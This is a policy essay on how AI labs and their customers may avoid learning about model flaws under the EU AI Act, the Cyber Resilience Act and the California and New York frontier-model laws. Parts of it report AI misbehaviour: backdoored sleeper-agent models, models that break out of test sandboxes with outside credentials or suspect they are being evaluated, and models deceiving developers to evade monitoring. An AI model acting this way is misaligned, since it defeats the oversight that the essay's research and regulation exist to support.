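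The Act applies to hosted AI models only indirectly. It generally doesn't cover software that runs solely on a supplier's computers, or medical devices, which have their own rules. But a March 2026 draft of the European Commission's guidance says that a maker should treat another company's hosted software much like a component if the maker's product needs it to work. If a firm sells a dictation app that people install on their laptops and that sends text to a lab's model, the firm would probably have to assess the security risks of relying on that model. The Act would not require the lab to give the firm test results.

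### Listing the ingredients

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers, in a format that a computer can search. A company with accurate SBOMs for all its products could have searched them for Log4j in minutes. An SBOM also makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about a flaw, because once a component is on the list and its flaw is in a public database, a court can easily conclude that the company knew. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason not to draw up an SBOM unless the law or a customer requires one.

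Evidence suggests that software bills of materials (SBOMs) are useful but unreliable. In *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023), Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed 65 more, and found that most third-party components came without an SBOM. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu and colleagues ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools produced conflicting results, and all four left out components. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an executive at Finite State, which sells software security tools, said many manufacturers still lacked accurate inventories. The executive has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is consistent with the research.

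The Cyber Resilience Act requires SBOMs, but they need to cover only "top-level dependencies", the components that a maker includes directly. Log4j was often several levels down, so a minimal list would miss it. Makers must show the list to the authorities on request but can keep it from their customers.

American policy has moved away from a general requirement. An executive order of May 2021 made SBOMs part of federal purchasing policy. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to get written assurances from software suppliers about their security practices, and said agencies could also ask for SBOMs. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted the government to explore a minimum standard of transparency for all its suppliers, but acknowledged that the tools needed work. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the 2022 policy, calling it unproven and burdensome. Each agency now decides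 for itself, and can still require SBOMs in its contracts. Medical devices are an exception. Since 2023, the law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give regulators an SBOM.

### Findings that nobody writes down

A company that has investigated a flaw can still avoid recording what it found. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on surveys and more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. They found that American companies often have a lawyer run the investigation after a breach. The lawyer hires the technical experts so that the company can later argue that legal privilege lets it withhold the experts' work from people suing it.

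Courts haven't always accepted this argument. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about the bank's breach, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers increasingly told investigators not to write a final report. Lawyers also told them not to recommend improvements and limited which of the company's staff could see the findings. As a result, the engineers responsible for preventing further attacks might never learn exactly how the breach had happened.

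These companies did investigate, but Wagner's penalty for knowledge gave them a reason not to write down what they found. The interviews can't show how many later breaches this practice caused. Privilege also has a benefit, since some companies might investigate less if every finding could be used in court. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose keeping investigations confidential whether or not a lawyer runs them, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical facts. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires companies to put some technical facts in writing, since their final reports must describe an exploited flaw and its severity.

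After an incident, an AI lab could likewise put a lawyer in charge of the investigation, take the results by phone and leave its safety team with no document to learn from. An outsider looking for strategic ignorance would then have to ask what the lab's staff were allowed to write down, as well as which tests they ran.

### Flaws in code and behaviour in models

The Log4j flaw has a public catalogue number, CVE-2021-44228, and a list of affected versions. A company that finds one of those versions in its product can replace it and check that the attack no longer works. Even so, the Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

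An invented drug dose is much harder to deal with, because no single line of code produces it and it may appear in only one note out of a thousand. The lab can train the model to make the error rarer, but the training may change other behaviour, and a clean test doesn't prove that the error has gone. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can apply a plausible fix and be wrong about whether it worked. It doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident, because the researchers planted it on purpose.

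An SBOM for AI may also fail to reveal behaviour that one model inherits from another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Someone inspecting the training data would have seen only numbers. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same base model, so an SBOM that recorded the base model would at least give a clue.

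Unlike Log4j's maintainers, a lab that hosts its own model knows which accounts use the model and can change it for all of them at once, although a change may break products that customers have already tested. Like Apache, the developer of an open-weights model can't make its users update.

The duty to report flaws to whoever maintains a component would transfer to AI fairly well, as would REACH's duty to pass hazards up the supply chain. Laws on frontier models already require labs to report some incidents to governments. A notes company that found a pattern of invented doses could also report it to the lab. The lab would then have actual knowledge, which might tempt it to make reports hard to send. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this by requiring makers to provide a contact address for reports and a policy for handling them. A similar rule for AI would also have to define a flaw. Nobody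 disputed that running an attacker's code was a flaw, but a lab and a hospital could easily disagree about whether one wrong dose in five thousand notes is.

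## The EU AI Act and the uses a provider has to foresee

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides duties among the companies in the value chain. Its heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states for it. A provider can therefore influence how much the law requires it to find out through what it writes in its instructions and sales material.

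### Who has which duties

The Act separates models from systems. For example, GPT is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built on it. A company that supplies a general-purpose model must document it, and the makers of the most powerful models must also test them for severe risks. The provider of a system is the company that develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. For the clinical notes tool, the lab provides the model, the notes company provides the system and the hospital is the deployer.

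A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product that EU law already requires an independent body to assess, as with many medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Or its purpose may be on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan.

The provider of a high-risk system must look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, make sure the system is accurate enough, and collect data on how it performs after sale. Schnurr notes that general EU product law requires providers of other systems to inform the authorities if they have reason to believe that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but doesn't require them to monitor the system. This duty depends almost entirely on what providers already know, so they have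 much less reason to look for harm.

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. The Act treats any use outside that purpose as misuse, even if it was predictable. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for foreseeable misuse, but providers of ordinary systems have no similar duty to ask whether customers are using their systems for high-risk purposes.

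Starting from the stated purpose makes sense because a regulator can read a manual more easily than it can find out what thousands of customers do, and the maker of an exam-scoring program can hardly hide what it is for. But this approach works badly for general-purpose systems, because their providers can truthfully describe them without mentioning any particular use.

### The Council's text of 2022

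National governments tried to solve this problem in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the negotiating position they adopted that December. Its Article 4b would have made general-purpose systems meet the requirements for high-risk systems if customers might use them in a high-risk way. The Commission would have had 18 months from the law's entry into force to adapt those requirements. Companies would have had to read "intended purpose" in the requirements as any possible high-risk use, so a provider couldn't have avoided them by leaving the purpose vague.

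Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. They had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detected misuse or was told about it had to take proportionate measures to prevent more of it.

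Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers and has excluded every high-risk use. Twenty of them, each paying €50,000 a year, still use the product to rank job applicants. If the provider surveys its customers, it finds the twenty and has to stop them, which could cost it €1 million a year in revenue. Because it now has good reason to expect misuse, it may also lose the exclusion and have to meet the high-risk requirements for the whole product. If it doesn't run the survey, it keeps the revenue and the exclusion until somebody complains.

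The strength of this incentive would have depended on how courts read "sufficient reasons", which the text left open. Any capable general-purpose system may be misused, so a strict court could have rejected almost every exclusion. A lenient court might have rejected an exclusion only if the provider had evidence that particular customers were misusing the system, in which case the provider's best strategy would have been not to collect such evidence.

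Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, wanted a less demanding condition than the Council's, under which a provider would have to exclude only "reasonably foreseeable" high-risk uses. This would have done little to make providers investigate, since a provider can exclude every high-risk use in one sentence without foreseeing any of them.

### When a customer changes the purpose

The final Act contains neither Article 4b nor Article 4c. It deals with the problem mainly in Article 25, which moves the provider's duties to whoever changes the system's purpose. Suppose an employer subscribes to a chat assistant whose provider hasn't offered it for recruitment, and starts ranking job applicants with it. This new purpose makes the assistant high-risk, so the employer becomes the provider of that system. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system,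 or if it puts its own name on one and no contract allocates the duties differently.

This rule applies even if the employer doesn't know that its recruiters are pasting CVs into the assistant. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes Article 25 as making accountability follow control, which is only partly true here. As the paper says, the employer controls the purpose, but the lab still controls the model, and the employer can't retrain it or inspect the data behind it.

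The employer therefore needs the original provider's help, which Article 25(2) requires. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 specifies that this help includes technical documents, technical access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

The provider has to report only known failures, so one that has never measured whether its assistant ranks women below equally qualified men has no such failure to report. An employer with access for testing can run the test itself, which partly makes up for this. But the employer probably has less expertise than the lab, and other employers may have to repeat the work.

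The larger weakness is that the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Unlike the Council's Article 4c, this exception doesn't mention good faith or require the provider to act when it learns that customers are ignoring the restriction. The exclusion now protects the provider less, since it releases the provider from helping its customer rather than from the high-risk requirements. But the provider can easily write one and keep collecting subscriptions from employers who ignore it. Under REACH, a chemical manufacturer that refuses to support a customer's use must at least explain why in writing.

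Under Article 25(4), a company that sets out to build a high-risk system from other companies' components must have a written agreement with each supplier. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply with the Act. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses. It exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so it also applies to the maker of an open-weights model. It doesn't specify how that maker would sign an agreement with someone who downloaded the model without telling it.

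Under Article 53, the notes company gets some information whether or not its product is high-risk. A model provider must document the model's capabilities and limitations for firms that intend to build on it. These documents must include, among other things, the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy and information about its training data. They don't have to include the results of the provider's tests, which go into a separate file that regulators can request. The notes company may therefore receive every required document without learning how often the model invents a dose. Most open-source models are exempt from both the documents for firms and the file for regulators.

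### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

On May 19, 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Paragraph 12 would make it much harder for providers of general-purpose systems to avoid that classification by not mentioning high-risk uses. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

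Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service wouldn't keep a system from being classed as high-risk if the provider's examples or presentation of the product in effect promote that use. Suppose a lab advertises its assistant for every task at work and shows a manager comparing job candidates with it, while its terms ban employment decisions. The lab would be the provider of a high-risk system. An employer who ranked applicants with it would ordinarily be only a deployer, because Article 25(1) transfers the provider's duties to someone who changes a system's purpose only if the system wasn't already high-risk.

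This test is better than the Council's because a provider loses little by studying its customers. The outcome depends on published materials and on what the system can do, both of which an outsider can examine. If the lab's data showed that a tenth of its customers were recruiters, an authority might cite this as evidence that use in recruitment was foreseeable, but it could usually make the same argument from the product's capabilities. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) includes foreseeability among the principles for dividing duties along the value chain. That principle can discourage strategic ignorance only if it covers what a provider could have foreseen, as paragraph 12 does.

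But the lab could also comply by removing the video, describing the assistant as a drafting tool and repeating the ban in every manual and sales presentation. Compliance with paragraph 12 doesn't depend on whether recruiters then stop using the assistant. If they don't, the lab has still kept it out of the high-risk category and can refuse them help under Article 25(2). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to consider the intended purpose when they prepare technical and marketing materials. Companies may be able to follow this sensible legal advice without finding out anything about their customers.

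This paragraph of the Commission's guidelines is also open to legal challenge. The Act defines a product's intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and treats foreseeable uses outside it as misuse. A lab could argue that the Commission has turned foreseeable misuse into intended use. The Commission could reply that by advertising a product for every use, a company specifies all those uses as intended. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

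Paragraph 12 concerns systems, so it would affect a lab's chat assistant more directly than a bare model the lab sells to software firms. The notes company would have to classify its own product, and the lab's duties to that company would come mainly from Articles 25(4) and 53.

Companies could comment on the draft until July 23. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have done so by early December. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) described these as still in development in June, and they don't appear to have come out either.

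### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

A downstream developer may also train a general-purpose model further (fine-tuning). *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that Commission guidance of July 18, 2025 uses computing power as an indication of whether this makes the developer the provider of a new model. The developer becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

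If training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to use more than 10²⁴. Where it can't know or estimate the original figure, the guidance sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. A developer that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes.

A developer can usually apply this test without learning anything about the model's behaviour, so the test doesn't reward ignorance. But it exempts nearly everyone. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. In the example, 1% is 3 × 10²² operations, about 33 times below the line. The same research studied fine-tuning and other modifications, such as giving models new tools, and found that most improved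 test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Other studies found that fine-tuning with little computation can remove a model's safeguards, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident. A firm may therefore make a model more dangerous without knowing it and without becoming its provider.

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with such firms. One is to regulate them directly, so that a regulator could act against a dangerous modification without relying on the lab. But there are many of these firms. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 in 2023. Many are small, and they may be unable to find a risk if they can't see inside the model.

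A second option is to make the lab deal with the risk, for example by testing the effects of fine-tuning before it releases a model, or by monitoring how customers modify it. Labs have the staff for this, and some already do it. But they can't predict every modification, and monitoring is impractical once a model's weights are public. A lab might also forbid useful modifications or store far more of its customers' data.

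The remaining option is to leave the matter to voluntary guidance and lawsuits. This spares small firms the cost of new rules, but victims would struggle to prove which company had been careless. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing voluntary guidance now and requiring labs to consider modifications to their models whenever lawmakers regulate the labs. They would add duties for downstream developers only if evidence of harm accumulates, and they admit that verifiable cases are scarce so far.

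The duty on labs to test likely modifications before release is the most useful part of this plan against strategic ignorance, because it applies whatever the lab knows about its customers. The plan for downstream developers is weaker. It would cover a firm that modifies an already regulated model if it "intentionally or knowingly" made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe it had created an unacceptable risk. A firm that never rechecked the safeguards after fine-tuning could avoid the first condition. Williams and colleagues call the second a backstop, and suggest that warnings from the lab, much greater capability or heavy use of computing power could trigger it. If neither company has tested the modified model, only heavy use of computing power could do so.

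### What customers can ask their suppliers

The Act doesn't specify what the notes company could demand from the lab under Article 25(4) if the company's tool were high-risk. Schnurr suggests what a supplier might provide for each of the main duties. For risk management, it might report the risks it has identified, what it has done about them and the tests it has run. For accuracy, it might explain how it measured performance, how performance varies and what makes it worse. After sale, it might report updates and serious incidents, including incidents in other customers' systems that use the same model.

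The question about tests is the most useful against strategic ignorance. If a lab answers that it has identified no risk, the customer can tell from its description of the tests whether it looked for any.

Schnurr would limit what customers can ask suppliers. A request would have to be necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and a supplier could refuse requests for anything beyond the state of the art. Customers could ask for more about components that strongly affect the system's risks, which should let them ask more about the model than about a search tool, for example. Sensitive material could go to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer, although he notes that the regulator option would need further guidance.

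He also wants companies to get information through the contracts they already have. The notes company would ask its cloud provider, which would ask the lab. This is more practical than expecting the notes company to find and sign an agreement with every distant supplier. But Article 25(4) largely leaves open what the lab owes the cloud provider, so a request could stop at the cloud provider.

Schnurr's most doubtful proposal is to let suppliers avoid the duties in Article 25(4) by ruling out high-risk uses, an exception the article doesn't contain. A supplier would lose this protection if it had a contract concerning the high-risk system and its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew of the use and accepted it. That would stop a lab from seeking hospitals as customers while banning medical use in its terms. But it would also bring back part of the incentive in the Council's text,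 because it would be harder to show that a lab knew what a customer was building if it hadn't asked.

| Rule or proposal | What a supplier gains by excluding high-risk uses | What defeats the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Council text of 2022, Article 4c | Freedom from the high-risk requirements | Bad faith, or sufficient reasons to expect misuse |
| Final Act, Article 25(2) | No duty to help a customer who changes the purpose | A lack of clarity |
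| Draft guidelines, paragraph 12 | The system stays out of the high-risk category | Materials that are inconsistent or in effect promote the use |
| Schnurr's proposal for Article 25(4) | No duty to share information | A contract concerning the system, with awareness and acceptance of the use |

Schnurr wants exclusions because he fears that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk customers at all, and that fields such as medicine could lose useful AI. His concern is serious, but it also suits companies that would have to answer the requests. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies as well as regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or advice. Schnurr states that the views are his own.

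It is still plausible, particularly for a supplier that earns little from high-risk customers and would have to answer many questions from them. Schnurr also identifies an opposing incentive: companies building high-risk systems have a reason to choose suppliers that help them comply. A lab could compete for hospital customers, for example, by offering good test results.

If a lab refuses to sell an employer access to a model, the employer knows it has to find another one. If the lab instead excludes the use in its terms but never enforces the exclusion, the employer goes on using the model without the lab's help, which is worse for the people the employer ranks. The Act could discourage this by letting a supplier rely on an exclusion only if it takes reasonable steps to enforce it. Those steps might include asking large customers what they use the model for and acting on the answers.

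### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason was the lack of technical standards explaining how to comply. European standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

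The duties for general-purpose models in Article 53 took effect earlier, in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. So a lab has to give the notes company its basic documents, but the company can't yet rely on Article 25(4) to demand more.

High-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep an old program for ranking job applicants outside the rules by leaving it unchanged, but a lab that keeps rebuilding its assistant is unlikely to stay outside them for long.

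## Laws on testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, apply according to how much computing power went into training. A lab therefore can't avoid them by describing its model narrowly, though it may be able to keep an assistant out of the EU's high-risk category that way. The laws deal with dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Labs look for these dangers with dangerous-capability evaluations. In a test of hacking ability, for example, testers might switch off the model's safeguards, ask it to break into a simulated company network and record how far it gets. The EU requires labs to run such tests. California and New York require the largest labs to publish and follow a plan for assessing their models, which leaves much more of the testing up to the labs.

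### Three laws compared

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Most of the detail on testing is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show the European Commission another adequate way to comply.

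The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories always to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, their results, a description of how they ran each test, and at least five random samples of the model's output. The AI Office can therefore judge how thoroughly the lab tested as well as what it found.

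*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework describing how they decide whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A framework with no assessments at all would probably break the law, but the law sets no minimum standard for them, so a lab can comply by promising an easy test, running it and publishing a summary.

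New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 made it closely resemble SB 53. But New York's financial regulator can write rules to implement the Act, while the agency that oversees SB 53 has no such general power, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a comparison by the law firm DWT. New York could presumably use this power to define an adequate assessment.

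| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test? | Yes, to a state-of-the-art standard | As its own framework provides | As its own framework provides |
| What must it look for? | The Code's four dangers and any other systemic risks | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Who sets the threshold? | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
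| What starts the clock for an incident report? | Becoming aware of the model's involvement (2 to 15 days) | Discovering the incident (15 days) | Concluding that it happened, or learning enough for a reasonable belief (72 hours) |
| Does use inside the company count? | Largely, but its use in research is unclear | Yes, through summaries of any assessments | Yes, through summaries of any assessments |

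Suppose the notes tool invents a dose and the patient dies. A lab that has signed the Code, and whose model has systemic risk, must report the death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved. Neither American law would require a report, because both cover a single death only if it results from a loss of control or from someone stealing or tampering with the model.

Both American laws also count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They sensibly exempt deception in tests designed to provoke it, so labs can run these tests without creating incidents they have to report. But a lab that closely monitors its models' everyday work will still have more to report than one that doesn't.

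Labs can use a new model internally long before outsiders have access. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that regulators may not see this use at all. California and New York require large developers to submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaking its own framework.

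It is less clear whether EU law covers unreleased models. The Code requires some testing during development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The European Commission explains in a question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that an exemption for purely internal processes doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. The Act would therefore probably cover an unreleased model that helps run the lab's business. But a lab that used the model only to develop its successor could argue that this was research.

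### Where not knowing still pays

A test reveals only the abilities that the testers draw out. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, and the lab's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches 50%. If the test allows one attempt, the model scores 10% and the lab can release it without those safeguards. But an attacker who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The lab's report would give the correct test score but badly mislead readers about what an attacker could do with the model. Researchers call this under-elicitation, and it can also happen when testers give the model worse tools than its users have.

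The Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. The lab must also leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests may have missed. But the Code requires tests to match the tools that customers already connect to similar models only "if such integrations are known" to the lab. A lab that hasn't asked its customers what they build can therefore test weaker set-ups than the ones they use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no rules on how thoroughly testers must draw out a model's abilities.

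Labs also write their own thresholds under all three laws. The Code requires measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The American laws mainly require companies to publish their approach, so a company can word a threshold ambiguously.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" cyber rating. The group said OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the company's framework required against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous, and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work towards goals on their own for long periods. Indirect tests and OpenAI's own experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.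 If OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguards depended on an ability that the company could measure only indirectly, and a better test might have found that ability and obliged OpenAI to apply them.

A company can also follow its procedures faithfully and still avoid the important question. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance.

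Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a lab can't report what it hasn't noticed. New York's wording stops a lab from delaying a report by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion, but only once the lab has learned the facts. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to monitor their models after release, check sources such as police reports, the press and social media for incidents, and make it easy for customers to report them. These steps would help even with an open-weights model, whose developer can't see how people use it.

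According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul's agreement with legislators let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated company has modified. That is fair when the developer can't find out more, but it could also excuse a developer that never asked. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

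Both states' fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. The EU can fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

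California may also have trouble finding violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Unwelcome results that labs published

Some of the largest labs nevertheless run expensive tests and publish unfavorable results. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, making Astra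 its first "Critical" model, and later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

Outside tests support OpenAI's assessment. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test on its hardest simulated company network. Both models took over the network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute hadn't planted a way in, but it had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows more about what the models can do than about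 what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

Anthropic's November 2026 figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), come from testing the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but reported that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being in a test than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves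 as intended, in 96% of cases.

Labs may publish such results partly to help their reputation. A "Critical" cyber rating is frightening, but it also advertises a very capable model. Some of the worst numbers, such as Anthropic's 39%, are for an older model and make its successor look better. Similarly, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Reputation explains Anthropic's warning about suspicion less well, because the warning weakens the evidence for the company's own "low" rating.

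Customers have a strong interest in some of these tests. A bank wants to know whether an AI agent will use passwords it wasn't given, but has less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Some of what labs published in 2026 must be due to regulation, since SB 53 now requires large developers to summarise their assessments. But regulation can't explain how the practice began, because California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

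That leaves sincere concern, which probably matters a great deal at some labs, though outsiders can't measure it separately. Such concern also tends to lead labs to set up permanent testing teams. Once a team exists, testing continues unless managers decide to stop it, which should make ignorance harder to choose.

This is strong evidence against the idea that leading labs generally avoid learning what their models can do. It is less informative about undisclosed tests, and about the many companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index that reported no pre-release risk tests when they launched their models.

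### Late, missing and thin reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report, called a model card, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Outside experts complained that the report contained too little detail to judge the model's risks. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July, also without a report. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish a model card until August.

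Google and xAI both said they had done the tests, so these cases are better evidence of reluctance to publish than of strategic ignorance. Readers can't always tell from a thin report whether a lab withheld its results or chose not to test.

SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day they release it. Companies could still make similar arguments for missing that deadline. Under the law, giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model isn't deployment, so a company might call an early release an evaluation, though this would be hard to defend if millions of people were using it. Each company also explains in its framework how it decides when an updated model has changed enough to need a new report. In the EU, a signatory can send its full report to the AI Office up to 15 working days late if it promptly sends an interim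 report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

### What outside evaluators can check

An outside team may draw out abilities that the lab's own testers missed, which makes under-elicitation harder to hide. It can also give rival labs' models the same test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. A lab would have trouble making that comparison, because it can't normally test a competitor's model with the safeguards off.

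The institute needs the labs' cooperation for such tests because it has no regulation to enforce, as the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter noted in 2025. A lab could refuse to let it test the next model, allow too little time, or provide only the version with full safeguards. An evaluator that wants to test a lab's later models may also hesitate to embarrass the lab. The tests of GPT-6 Astra can't show how serious this problem is, because Irregular and the institute both agreed with OpenAI's conclusions.

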